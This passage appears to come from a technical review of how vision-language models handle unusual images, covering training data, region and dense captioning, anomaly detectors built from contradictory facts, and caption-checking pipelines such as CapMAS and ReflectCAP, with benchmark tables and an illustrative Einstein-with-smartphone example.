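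| COCO-Counterfactuals | Yes, by matching captions to pictures | Rarely, because most swaps are ordinary |
| Image-DPO pairs | Partly, when an edit removes something | Only if the generated picture is strange |
| Deng and colleagues' edited pairs | Yes | Partly |
| HII-DPO pairs | Yes | No |

Deng and colleagues' data comes closest to combining the two. In 15,738 of the 19,453 pairs, the rejected answer contained an invented detail, and the editing program changed the picture to make that detail true. The model therefore has to mention the detail when describing the edited picture and omit it when describing the original. However, models tend to invent details that are typical of the scene. If a model has wrongly mentioned a sink in a kitchen, adding one makes the kitchen more ordinary. The same procedure would suit unusual elements better if the program added something unlikely and rewrote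 the description to mention it.

Each strange picture would also need an ordinary counterpart. The worked examples used by Wang and colleagues lowered accuracy on normal animals. Training on a similar mixture could do the same, and the effect would be harder to undo than that of a prompt.

### Whether the gains carry over

A model can do better on strange images by learning patterns specific to one collection. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues trained and tested on different images from WHOOPS!, but the same group of designers had made them all with the same instructions. The results therefore can't show how well the model would do on other kinds of strange images.

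COCO-Counterfactuals gives a rough idea of how much smaller the gain from training on synthetic pictures can be when models are tested on real photographs. Le and colleagues trained several models on the collection's pictures, which improved their scores at matching unseen pictures and captions from the same collection by an average of 24% relative to their earlier scores. They also trained CLIP and tested it on Flickr30k, a set of real photographs. Training on 13,928 ordinary COCO pairs raised its average score from 84.1 to 89.1, and adding about 21,000 synthetic pairs raised it only to 89.5. These models match text to pictures rather than write descriptions, and the Flickr30k photographs were ordinary ones.

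Image-DPO has better evidence of transfer than HII-DPO. Luo and colleagues trained a model on altered versions of ordinary scenes, and it did slightly better on ViLP images, such as ring-shaped soccer balls, without having trained on them. HII-DPO's training and test images came from different photograph collections, but both sets showed scenes with an object covered, so they were more alike than Image-DPO's.

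Different kinds of oddities may need different training. On ContraSense, GPT-4.1 answered every question about an image correctly for 59% to 62% of the images in four of the categories, but for only 45% of the images in which an object's state or use conflicts with what it is. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), which tests models on edited images, GPT-5 answered 85% of the questions about industrial scenes correctly but only 15% of the counting questions. When it miscounted, it almost always gave the usual number.

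The same benchmark shows that the older models used in the training studies reveal little about newer, larger ones. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered 74% of the questions about whether something is present, compared with 32% for the 8-billion-parameter version. On counting, the larger model scored 13% and the smaller one 15%. HII-DPO's large gains on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, concern the presence of objects. A newer, larger model may have less to gain there but still need help with counting, such as noticing that a bird has three legs.

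Real photographs are the hardest case to prepare for, because accidents can't be arranged on demand. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* pairs two real tissue slides with opposite findings instead of editing images. A photographer could do the same for small oddities by photographing a room with and without a misplaced object. *CAVE* notes that its photographs are too few for training, but they could be used to test models trained on synthetic pictures. Its normal photographs would give at least a first indication of false alarms.

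## Dense and region-level captioning

In dense captioning, the model describes every part of a picture, on the assumption that any odd part will be among them. This does not require training on strange pictures, and nobody has to suspect in advance that, for example, Einstein is holding a smartphone.

A developer can ask for one long caption of the whole image or for a region-level caption, which describes a single marked or cropped part. A system can also caption many regions separately and have a language model merge the results. An unusual object then appears in the final text only if the system selects a region that contains it, the captioner names it correctly, and the language model keeps it when merging. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the final text would mention the object in only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51% of cases.

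The evidence that dense captions help with unusual elements is indirect. The studies below used unusual images only to test question answering, and they scored descriptions only on images that were not chosen for being unusual. No published study seems to have scored dense captions against annotated anomalies such as those in *CAVE*.

### Long captions of the whole image

One way to get fuller captions is to train a model on detailed captions written by people. In *ReflectCAP*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this with 9,647 human captions of photographs from the DOCCI collection. They also trained the same models on captions that their own method generated for the same photographs. This method guides a model with notes on its usual errors and omissions.

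They scored captions of other images with the CapMAS paper's measures of factuality (precision) and coverage (questions answered from the caption alone).

| Training captions | InternVL3.5-4B, factuality | InternVL3.5-4B, coverage | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, factuality | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 54.9 | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| Written by people | 58.2 | 56.5 | 57.1 | 58.0 |
| Generated by ReflectCAP | 66.5 | 61.6 | 69.9 | 63.5 |

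After training on the human captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made false claims 43% of the time, up from 32%, and its coverage hardly changed. Min and colleagues suggest that the human captions contained details the models could not make out, so the models learned to state such details anyway.

Their prompting results fit this explanation. Placing three human captions in the prompt as examples lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's factuality from 68.3 to 49.9. The stronger GPT-4.1-mini lost less than 2 points of factuality, and its coverage rose from 68.1 to 71.5.

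This complicates the case for training on human captions of strange scenes. If a model can't detect the phone in Einstein's hand, training it on a caption that names the phone may teach it to guess. Captions generated by a model are less likely to mention things it can't detect, but they may leave out the oddities it misses.

### Why isolating a part can help

VLMBias provides the result closest to the claim behind region-level captioning. Its altered images include a car logo with an extra ring. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds and repeated their counting questions. For animals and logos, they cut out the target object with a segmentation program. For flags, game boards and other computer-drawn images, they used code to remove the surroundings or substantially change their appearance. The table gives percentages.

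| Model | Accuracy, original background | Accuracy, background removed | Bias rate, original background | Bias rate, background removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02 | 40.73 | 76.79 | 39.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.59 | 42.54 | 76.63 | 39.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.88 | 39.65 | 76.62 | 32.74 |
| o3 | 18.50 | 35.25 | 74.81 | 34.64 |
| o4-mini | 20.25 | 32.54 | 73.66 | 28.47 |
| Average | 17.05 | 38.14 | 75.70 | 35.12 |

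Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points and the bias rate fell by 40.58. Asking the same models to double-check their answers had helped far less.

A likely reason is that the surroundings bias the model toward typical details. The front of an Audi biases it toward describing a logo with four rings. Without the car, that bias is weaker, but all five rings are still visible.

Removing the background made the models much less likely to give the usual count, but correct answers rose by only about half as much as usual answers fell. The rest of the drop became other wrong answers, which rose from about 7% to 27% of the total and reached 39% for o4-mini. The published comparison covers only the altered images, so it doesn't show whether the models became less accurate on ordinary ones.

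Other ways of making the subject harder to recognise have had smaller effects. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that flipping VLMBias images, which hides nothing, lowered the bias rate of 14 models from 76.7% to 70.9% on four kinds of counting question, but raised accuracy only from 11.6% to 13.3%. Adding a prompt that also made the subject less familiar raised accuracy to 20.7%.

In the CounterCount test, Alzahrani and colleagues blurred the background and the rest of the animal or object. This lowered the bias rate by 4.8 points, and correct answers replaced nearly all of the biased answers it removed. They suggest the blur couldn't fully prevent recognition, since the shape of a leg or feather can reveal a bird. But hiding more would have made it unclear whether the parts belonged to one animal or several.

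*Seeing What Is Actually There* tests crops more directly. It gave eight models either a crop of the altered part or a panel with that part enlarged, and asked the same questions as for the whole picture. The crop raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points, and the enlarged panel raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. For five of the six open models, even the better of the two views lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 5.7 points.

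The effect also depended on the question. Crops raised average accuracy by 4.4 points on questions about the features of common objects, but the enlarged panel lowered it by 3.1 points on counting. The counting result conflicts with Vo and colleagues' conclusion that accurate cropping would make models much better at counting. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because they mentioned the usual fact before asking the question, which a request for a description wouldn't do. But the crops were centred on parts already known to be altered, and a captioning system would have to find those parts.

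### How a region captioner works

Lian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Describe Anything*, built a model specifically for captioning regions. Their Describe Anything Model (DAM) lets the user mark a region with a click, a scribble, a box or an outline. If a user marks Einstein's phone, the process is as follows:

1. A segmentation program turns the mark into a mask, which records exactly which pixels belong to the phone.
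2. The system draws a box around the mask and makes it three times as wide and three times as high. If the phone measures 40 by 60 pixels, the crop measures 120 by 180, so it probably includes the hand.
3. One image encoder processes the whole picture together with its mask, and another processes the crop together with its mask.
4. In each layer, the encoder for the crop takes in information from the whole picture.
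5. A language model uses the resulting features to write the caption.

The fourth step uses cross-attention, in which the crop's features *h* draw on the whole picture's features *z*:

$$h' = h + \tanh(\gamma) \times \text{CrossAttn}(h, z)$$

The number γ starts at zero, so at first the whole picture contributes nothing. Training then adjusts how much it contributes.

DAM was trained on about 1.5 million captioned regions. For some, a VLM expanded short human labels into detailed captions. For the rest, an early version of DAM captioned regions of web images, and a filter based on CLIP kept the captions that seemed to match. This filter could discard accurate captions of unusual elements, since Qu and Xie found that CLIP is less accurate when an object appears alongside things it rarely appears with.

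Lian and colleagues also created DLC-Bench, a test in which a language model checks each caption against a set of questions, 892 in all. Positive questions concern details that the caption should contain. A correct detail earns a point, an omission earns nothing and a wrong detail loses a point. On negative questions, a caption earns credit for leaving out things that are absent or lie outside the region. The table shows how the score depends on DAM's input.

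| Input | Positive | Negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 32.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Tight crop | 43.5 | 76.6 | 60.1 |
| Wider crop | 47.3 | 83.6 | 65.4 |
| Whole image and wider crop, with cross-attention | 52.3 | 82.2 | 67.3 |

Most of the improvement came from cropping, which supports the idea that an enlarged view can reveal details a model misses when someone only points to the region. Adding the whole image raised scores on the positive questions by another 5 points, which suggests that context also helps the model describe the region. Placing a tight crop alongside the whole image without cross-attention gave an average of only 42.4, worse than the whole image alone.

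The negative questions make DLC-Bench a poor test of whether captions mention some unusual elements. A caption of the phone could lose a point for mentioning the man holding it, because he is outside the region, even though he is the reason the phone is unusual.

### Oddities that lie between the parts

Two region captions of the Einstein picture might read "an elderly man with white hair" and "a black smartphone". Both are true, but neither describes anything strange. The reader can't tell that the phone is out of place unless the description also identifies Einstein. Other oddities can go unmentioned, as these examples from earlier tests suggest.

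| Unusual element | What separate region captions would probably contain |
|---|---|
| A black banana | The wrong colour, because it is visible within the region |
| A boat in a bathroom | A boat and a bath, which reveal the oddity if the merged text includes both |
| A cat towering over buildings | A cat and some buildings, with no comparison of their sizes |
| A chair floating in mid-air | A chair, unless the crop also shows the empty space beneath it |
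| A lift with no button for the second floor | The other buttons, because a missing button has no region of its own |

Too little context can also lead a model to report something unusual that isn't there. In one published example, DAM described a frog-shaped slipper as "a bright green frog". Lian and colleagues expect broader training data to reduce such errors. *Grasp Any Region* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the mistake to DAM making too little use of the surrounding bedroom, where a slipper is much more likely than a frog.

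But if a real frog were sitting in the bedroom, the same context would favour the wrong answer. Removing the context helped models with Vo and colleagues' altered images because it weakened a misleading expectation, whereas identifying the slipper depends on a correct expectation drawn from the context. No single crop size is likely to suit both cases.

Wang and colleagues designed their model, Grasp Any Region (GAR), to keep more of the context. It encodes the whole picture before extracting the features of each marked region, so those features include information about the surroundings. It can also take several regions at once and describe how they are related, for example, that a person is riding a bicycle.

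In 204 tests of such relations, DAM described the relation correctly 13.1% of the time, GPT-4o 51.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.3%. GAR's larger version has a published total of 62.2%, although its scores on the two parts of the test, 66.0% and 64.5%, imply about 65%. DAM's low score is unsurprising because it was designed to describe one region at a time.

These results show that a model can often describe a relation when someone marks the regions involved. For an oddity no one anticipated, the system would have to choose the regions itself. A picture with 20 regions has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, most of which aren't worth describing.

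### Merging the captions of many regions

A simpler approach is to caption each region separately and have the model that merges the captions add the relations between regions. Oliveira, Teodoro and Martins de Matos (2025) captioned 52,016 film stills this way in *GroundCap*.

A detector looks for 132 classes of objects and background areas. It discards detections with a confidence below 0.7 and keeps at most 40. The VLM Pixtral captions the whole still and a crop of each detected object. A language model then combines these captions, the objects' classes and positions, and a list of 51 permitted actions.

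Finally, a program compares the objects in the merged caption with the detector's list and calculates precision and recall, treating the list as complete and correct. If the F1 score is below 0.9, the program prompts the model to add, remove or correct specific objects, for up to ten attempts.

This check can help catch omissions, because a phone on the detector's list counts as missing if the caption doesn't mention it. But a caption can pass the threshold without mentioning the phone. If the detector finds ten objects and the caption mentions only the other nine, precision is 1, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.95.

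The check can also remove a correct mention. Suppose the detector finds four objects but misses the phone, and the caption correctly names all five. Precision is then 4/5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.89, so the program prompts the model to remove or correct the phone. If the detector had found ten objects, a caption that named those ten and one more would still pass. The risk is therefore greatest in pictures with few objects, which include many of the generated images used to test unusual elements.

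The detector's list also gives only the class of each object, so a three-legged bird is listed simply as a bird. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector mistakes a cat for a dog, their measure counts "dog" as correct.

People gave the automatic captions an average of 4.19 out of 5 for covering the detected objects and 4.13 for accuracy. The F1 score had almost no correlation with these ratings, so passing the check is a poor predictor of how people will rate a caption. The study also didn't compare the merged captions with Pixtral's initial captions of the whole stills, so it doesn't measure how much the region captions added.

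### Asking a language model what else to look for

GroundCap can detect only its 132 classes. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit by having a language model suggest what to look for. The system is meant for large images that lose small details when a VLM shrinks them.

A VLM first writes a detailed caption, and GPT-4o extracts the main objects from it. GPT-4o then proposes other objects that often occur with them. For a table and a chair, it might propose a lamp, books or a cup. Three detectors that accept any object name then search the image for both the extracted and the proposed objects.

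If the detectors' combined confidence in a new object is at least 0.5, the VLM captions a crop of it. GPT-4o, which doesn't see the image, then rewrites the original caption to add the new objects and remove any previously mentioned objects that none of the three detectors found.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 266 crowded photographs. Another VLM scored the captions from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.68 to 0.73 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 0.83 to 0.84 for Qwen2-VL, which already handled large images better. The photographs had no labels for unusual elements, so these scores don't show whether the additions included any.

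Because this method bases its proposals on what usually occurs together, it should favour expected objects. It could miss unusual objects and fill captions with typical ones that aren't in the image.

The results don't support the first concern. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o answer POPE's questions from the captions alone, including questions about absent objects that often accompany those in the picture. Judging from the published scores for LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o wrongly confirmed 14.9% of these absent objects before the changes and 13.2% afterwards, while correctly confirming 13.2% of present objects before and 16.1% afterwards. The detectors therefore seem to have rejected enough of the typical but absent objects. This evidence is weak, however, because GPT-4o did slightly worse than guessing with the original captions, which suggests a problem with the questions or their scoring.

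The design could cause the method to miss unusual objects, but no experiment has tested this. For a photo of a bathroom with a boat in it, GPT-4o would probably propose towels, soap and a mirror. If the first caption omits the boat, the detectors won't search for it, even though they could recognise it. If the first caption mentions the boat but all three detectors miss it, GPT-4o deletes it from the caption.

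Einstein's phone is an exception to this argument. If the first caption mentions only a man and a desk, a phone is an ordinary object to propose, so the system might well find it. The phone is unlikely only to someone who knows the man is Einstein. Proposals based on co-occurrence may therefore work when each object is common and only the combination is strange, but they are poorly suited to objects that don't belong in the setting.

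A developer could also ask the language model to list objects that would be surprising in the scene. But there are far more surprising objects than typical ones, and each extra name adds another chance of a false detection.

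## Pipelines that check an image before or after describing it

A pipeline adds model calls before or after the one that writes the description. In one design, a detector first decides whether the image is strange, and the program asks for oddities only if it is. In another, a checker compares a draft description with the image, and a language model then rewrites the draft. GroundCap similarly checked captions against a list of detected objects, but the checkers below are VLMs, which can judge any statement.

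Researchers tested the detectors on strange pictures but scored only the verdict, "normal" or "strange". They tested the checkers on plain descriptions of ordinary pictures, using scores that cover all the content. Nobody counted how many unusual elements the final descriptions mentioned.

### Looking for contradictions

Prior-driven errors can give a strange picture away. If a model makes several statements about the Einstein picture, one may have him holding a notebook and another a smartphone, whereas its statements about an ordinary picture should agree. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Fight Hallucinations, Use Them*, built a detector on this idea:

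1. LLaVA 1.6, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, writes five one-sentence facts about the picture, using a search method that penalises repetition.
2. A much smaller language model compares every pair of facts. It estimates the probability that the first entails the second (if the first is true, so is the second) and the probability that it contradicts it.
3. The program combines these estimates into one score and calls the picture strange if the score is low.

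The score for a pair is

$$s = 1.75 \times \text{entailment} - 2 \times \text{contradiction}$$

and the program adds up the scores for both directions. With invented numbers, suppose the notebook and smartphone facts have an entailment of 0.02 and a contradiction of 0.90 each way. Their combined score is 2 × (0.035 − 1.8) ≈ −3.5. A fact about Einstein's white hair hardly bears on either, so its pairs score close to 0.

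Five facts make ten pairs, and the program sorts the pairs' scores into a low group and a high group, then averages the low group. This method correctly classified 72.55% of 204 WHOOPS! pictures, half of them weird and half their normal counterparts. Using only the lowest score reduced accuracy to 63.73%, perhaps because two facts can disagree for a harmless reason. LLaVA did little better than guessing (52.45%) when asked directly whether a picture was unusual. Rykov and colleagues call their method zero-shot, meaning it needs no training examples, but they used labelled pictures to choose the weights.

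In an example from Rykov and colleagues, one fact about a picture of a two-headed camel mentions "the camel", another mentions "the camels", and a third describes the picture as a digitally manipulated image of a camel with two heads. They present these facts as hallucinations, but the third correctly identifies the oddity. The detector uses that fact only to help calculate a number, so the reader never sees it.

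The method also depends on the model being wrong only some of the time. If all five facts mention a notebook, they don't contradict each other. The same is true if all five mention the smartphone, because "Einstein is holding a smartphone" conflicts with what people know about history rather than with the other facts. The detector would therefore classify the picture as normal if the model always recognised the phone.

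### A classifier trained on simple facts

*Through the Looking Glass* (2025), by much the same team, avoids this problem by training a classifier on the facts. LLaVA again lists simple facts, and a text encoder turns each one into a vector *v*. The classifier gives each fact a weight *a*, takes the weighted average of the vectors, and converts it into a probability that the picture is strange:

$$a_i = \text{softmax}(w \cdot v_i + b) \qquad P(\text{strange}) = \sigma\Big(c \cdot \sum_i a_i v_i + d\Big)$$

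Training adjusts *w*, *b*, *c* and *d*, while LLaVA and the text encoder stay fixed. A single strange fact can now be enough to mark the image as strange. For a picture of a man vacuuming a beach, the fact describing this activity had a raw weight of 2.38, and the fact describing the vacuum cleaner as silver had a raw weight of −0.25.

The paper's own collection, WEIRD, contains 824 generated pictures covering 181 kinds of violation. For each new kind, GPT-4o wrote a normal caption and a strange one, such as a whisk beating eggs and a whisk hammering nails. Successful pairs became examples for the next round.

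The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. Both collections are balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | WHOOPS! | WEIRD |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 81.6 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B, asked directly | 56.9 | 61.2 |
| Contradictions between facts | 72.6 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B, reading the facts | 73.0 | 82.9 |
| Classifier on LLaVA 13B's internal activations | 73.5 | 85.3 |
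| Classifier on the facts | 73.5 | 87.6 |

On WHOOPS!, the trained classifier got about two more pictures right than the contradiction method. Its score was the best of 12 combinations of VLM and text encoder, and the second-best reached only 69.2%. The list of facts may not be essential, since a simple classifier that used LLaVA's internal activations did about as well without it.

The result on WEIRD is higher than the human one. This may be because the correct answer depends on which caption produced the picture, so a classifier can gain by learning habits of the picture generator or of LLaVA that are unrelated to common sense. On WHOOPS!, for example, LLaVA's facts included a word such as "digital", "artistic" or "rendering" for 68 of the 102 strange pictures and 37 of the 102 normal ones. A program that checked only for these words would have been right 65% of the time. The words would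 be little help with a real photograph of something unusual, such as a lift that has no button for the second floor.

Still, the classifier learned more than the quirks of one collection, since it correctly classified 83.1% of the WEIRD pictures after training on WHOOPS! alone. This transfer was fairly easy, because the first WEIRD pictures were based on WHOOPS! examples.

### What a flag can do for a description

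Both detectors flag a picture as strange without identifying what is strange about it. To get a better description, the program would have to act on the flag, for example by asking the model to mention anything unusual. Making that request only for flagged pictures could limit the harm it does to descriptions of ordinary ones, although neither paper tested this.

The benefit depends on how common unusual photographs are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs contain something unusual and the classifier is right 87.6% of the time for both kinds. It would flag about 44 of the unusual photographs and 118 of the ordinary ones, so 73% of its flags would be wrong. Even so, the request would be added for only about 118 ordinary photographs, compared with all 950 if every prompt included it.

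The trained classifier's weights could help identify the unusual element, which the flag alone does not do. In the published examples, the weights are highest for the strangest facts, so the program could pass the top-ranked fact to the model that writes the description. This works only if LLaVA has already included the oddity in one of its facts. A model can hardly avoid mentioning a man vacuuming a beach when he fills the picture, but it can much more easily leave out a phone in someone's hand.

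### Splitting a draft and deleting false claims

CapMAS, by Lee and colleagues, checks a finished draft. A language model splits the draft into single claims, and a VLM judges each claim separately against the picture, answering "True" or "False". The language model then receives the draft with the lists of accepted and rejected claims, and removes the rejected ones from the draft.

The pipeline checks claims separately because errors late in a long caption are hard to detect in context. A preliminary experiment compared two ways of detecting false objects in captions by LLaVA-NeXT. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, using the model's confidence in each word scored 57.5, while asking separately whether each object was in the photo scored 81.4.

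A third method had the model write 40 captions and treated objects that appeared in few of them as suspect. It scored 73.5 but could be a poor choice for unusual elements. If only three of the 40 captions mention Einstein's phone, the method treats that as evidence that the phone isn't in the image.

CapMAS turns the VLM's answer into a hallucination score:

$$H = -\log \max\big(p(\text{True}) - p(\text{False}),\ \epsilon\big)$$

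The tiny positive number ε keeps the logarithm defined. (The printed formula has "min" instead of "max", evidently by mistake.) CapMAS keeps a claim if *H* is no higher than a threshold π. If the probabilities of "True" and "False" sum to 1, a claim passes a threshold of 1.0 when *p*(True) is at least (1 + *e*<sup>−1</sup>)/2 = 0.68. The table shows the results when LLaVA-NeXT-7B checked its own captions at three thresholds.

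| Threshold π | Lowest *p*(True) that passes | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 59.9 | 47.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 72.2 | 46.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 76.9 | 43.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 76.8 | 40.0 |

The first check removed many false claims with little loss of coverage. The strictest check lowered coverage by another 3.7 points without raising precision, so roughly three-quarters of the extra claims it removed must have been true, about the same share as among the claims it kept.

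A weak checker can also make a strong model's captions less complete. When LLaVA-NeXT-13B checked captions by GPT-4V, precision rose from 77.1 to 85.3, but coverage fell from 53.5 to 48.4. Lee and colleagues attribute the lost coverage to details that GPT-4V had recognised but the checker took for hallucinations. A better checker, InternVL-Chat-V1.5, raised precision to 82.1 and left coverage unchanged.

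Even a perfect checker could not add the smartphone to a draft that omits it, because it checks only claims from the draft and the rewriting model does not receive the image. If the draft describes Einstein with a notebook, CapMAS can at best delete the notebook, which replaces an error caused by the captioning model's priors with an omission.

### Letting a model correct its own draft

Having a model look at the image again to add what it left out changes little and can make the description worse. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4V compare its caption with the image, correct any errors and make the caption more complete. After one round, precision fell from 77.1 to 72.3 and coverage from 53.5 to 50.4. After three rounds, they were down to 69.8 and 49.7.

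Min and colleagues tried a single round of self-correction on eight newer models, and the F1 score changed by between −2.3 and +0.7 points. They conclude that models have trouble finding errors in their own captions. This agrees with the small gains Vo and colleagues got from telling models to double-check a count. On the second pass, the model's input also includes its own draft, which may already contain the word "notebook".

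### Notes on what a model invents and overlooks

ReflectCAP, the method that Min and colleagues propose, tells the model in advance which mistakes it tends to make. The preparation takes 30 images with detailed human captions:

1. The model describes each image in its usual way.
2. It then compares its description with the image and the human caption, and lists what it invented and what it missed.
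3. It merges these lists into at most five short notes on what to avoid and five on what to include.

GPT-4.1-mini's notes cover what to include, such as counts and distinctive markings, and what to avoid, such as unsupported details of signs and logos.

For each new picture, the model writes a cautious caption with the first set of notes and a detailed caption with the second. A third call keeps the cautious caption unchanged and adds only elements from the detailed caption that the cautious one doesn't mention, after checking them against the image.

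The table compares the methods on 400 images with detailed human descriptions. Each model carries out every step itself, on its own captions.

| Method | GPT-4.1-mini, precision | Recall | F1 | InternVL3.5-38B, precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 83.6 | 68.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 | 57.8 | 64.3 |
| Self-correction | 82.6 | 69.3 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 65.0 |
| CapMAS | 84.2 | 67.7 | 75.1 | 78.6 | 57.5 | 66.4 |
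| ReflectCAP | 83.8 | 72.0 | 77.5 | 73.7 | 64.2 | 68.6 |

CapMAS lowered recall on all eight models in the study, as expected of a method that only deletes text. ReflectCAP raised recall on all eight, by 1.3 to 6.4 points, and had the highest F1 score each time. CapMAS had higher precision than ReflectCAP on every model. For GPT-4.1-mini, much of ReflectCAP's advantage may come simply from information about what a detailed caption looks like, since putting three human captions in the prompt raised recall almost as much.

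Unlike CapMAS, ReflectCAP can add a smartphone that the first caption omitted. But Min and colleagues designed the step that merges its notes to keep errors that recur across images and drop one-off mistakes, and oddities are by nature one-offs. None of the ten notes they publish for everyday scenes includes an instruction to describe anything unexpected. The note on counts might help with a three-legged bird, but no note covers a phone in the wrong person's hand.

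The merging rule creates a second problem because the model must not change any count, colour or position in the cautious caption. If that caption doesn't mention Einstein's hands, the merge can add the phone. If it says that he is holding a notebook, the notebook is supposed to stay, even when the detailed caption correctly mentions a phone. Similarly, a bird wrongly described as having two legs will keep them. The rule therefore works much better for omissions than for prior-driven errors.

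Notes can also prompt a model to describe more than it can make out. In one example, a note about exact positions led Qwen3-VL-8B to add, falsely, that a chicken stood slightly higher than a goat's head. Min and colleagues suggest using an independent checker for the merging step.

A developer could derive the notes from other pictures. When Min and colleagues used 30 fashion photographs, the notes covered collars, linings and fit instead, with no change to the method. Thirty strange pictures, with human captions that name the oddity, might produce a note about objects that don't belong. Nobody seems to have tried this. It would also need a test on ordinary pictures, since a note that always applies would prompt the model to look for oddities in every picture.

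### Closer views and comparison images

The checking step relies on a VLM accepting a true statement even when it is surprising. *Seeing What Is Actually There* gives reason to doubt this. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, has 1,469 altered images, with ordinary versions for comparison. The alterations remove expected parts, change counts, edit fashion logos or common objects, or paste the tumour area from one type of brain scan into another. The score distinguishes between correct answers, the usual wrong answer, and all other answers.

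InternVL3.5-38B, one of the models in the ReflectCAP comparison, answered 4.0% of the counting questions about altered images correctly and gave the usual number for 85.0%. The prompts mentioned the usual fact first, which may have contributed to the errors, but it would still be risky to rely on this model to check whether a bird in a draft description really has three legs.

The second part of the study, PriVE-Tools, covers boxes and outlines as well as the crops and enlarged panels described earlier, which helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly not the open models. Some apparent improvements only changed the kind of error. With crops, InternVL3.5-38B gave the usual answer 2.8 points less often, but its accuracy fell by 5.7 points because unclear or irrelevant answers became more common.

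In another experiment, each model saw the ordinary and altered pictures together, with neutral labels, and had to compare them. Seven of the eight models improved, including GPT-5, which rose from 46.7% to 54.5%. Gemma 3 12B fell by 8.0 points. The table gives averages over all eight models, in percent and percentage points.

| What was altered | Accuracy, altered picture alone | Change with comparison picture | Change in usual wrong answers |
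|---|---|---|---|
| Expected part removed | 52.8 | −17.4 | +11.2 |
| Count | 17.0 | +12.1 | −20.3 |
| Fashion logo or pattern | 29.5 | +9.9 | −7.9 |
| Common object | 53.9 | +12.6 | −12.1 |
| Brain scan | 34.6 | +7.8 | −4.2 |

The models became considerably worse at noticing a missing part when they were also given an ordinary picture for comparison, even though the comparison should have made this easier. They may have seen the part in the ordinary picture and attributed it to the picture that lacked it. Comparing two pictures is also a different task from answering a question about one, so the extra evidence may not explain all of the change.

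The larger obstacle for a description pipeline is that a user's photograph doesn't come with an ordinary version of the same scene for comparison. An image generator could make one, but it would differ from the photograph in many other ways, and the model would have to identify which difference mattered.

### The Einstein picture, from first look to final sentence

The following example combines a detector with CapMAS. The model's statements and probabilities are invented for illustration. The picture shows Einstein at a desk with a lamp, holding a smartphone.

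The detector's VLM lists five facts about the image, one of which mentions a notebook and another a smartphone. This contradiction gives the image a low score, so the program flags it as strange and asks for a description that includes anything unusual. The model writes, "Albert Einstein sits at a desk with a lamp and a globe, holding a smartphone." This draft mentions the out-of-place smartphone, but it also includes a globe that isn't in the image.

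CapMAS splits the draft into four claims and checks them with the threshold at 1.0.

| Claim | True? | *p*(True) | *H* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein is sitting at a desk | Yes | 0.98 | 0.04 | Kept |
| There is a lamp on the desk | Yes | 0.95 | 0.11 | Kept |
| There is a globe on the desk | No | 0.30 | Very high | Deleted |
| **Einstein is holding a smartphone** | **Yes** | **0.60** | **1.61** | **Deleted as implausible** |

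The final sentence is "Albert Einstein sits at a desk with a lamp." Precision has risen from 3/4 to 1, but the only unusual element, the smartphone, is gone. The checker gave it a probability of 0.60, below the required 0.68. An ordinary object with equally clear evidence in the picture might well have passed, because its prior probability would have been higher.

In this pipeline, the detector flagged the picture, but the final sentence contains nothing strange. The program could treat this mismatch, which CapMAS alone would not reveal, as a reason to reconsider the deleted claims. It could ask what the man is holding, without suggesting an answer, or write "what appears to be a smartphone" when the checker is undecided. These safeguards are untested, and PriVE-Tools suggests that many open models would give the usual answer again.

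### Training one model to replace the pipeline

Pipelines are slow, and their checkers can also accept wrong descriptions. Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026), in *A Glance Is All You Need*, cite earlier work in which language models used as judges accepted about 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A judge this lenient would probably accept a plausible but wrong mention of a notebook. Jain and colleagues therefore try to get the benefit of checking through training, so that the model needs only one pass.

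Their method, SimLoss, uses COCO photographs without captions. A separate, frozen model turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The captioning model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, processes the same photograph, and a small network converts its internal activations into a list of the same length. For a batch of *N* photographs, let *s<sub>ij</sub>* be the similarity between the embedding of photograph *i* and the captioning model's version of photograph *j*. The loss is

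$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close matches. The loss is low when each photograph matches its own version better than the others. If the captioning model retained only "a man at a desk", it would confuse all the photographs of men at desks, so training pushes it to retain details that tell them apart. After training, the developer discards the embedding model and the small network.

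The table shows the results on the same 400 images that Min and colleagues used.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average words | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.84 | 60.02 | 68.15 | 348 | 8.66 |
| CapMAS | 84.67 | 60.03 | 70.25 | 190 | 115.31 |
| SimLoss | 84.85 | 59.91 | 70.23 | 115 | 5.77 |

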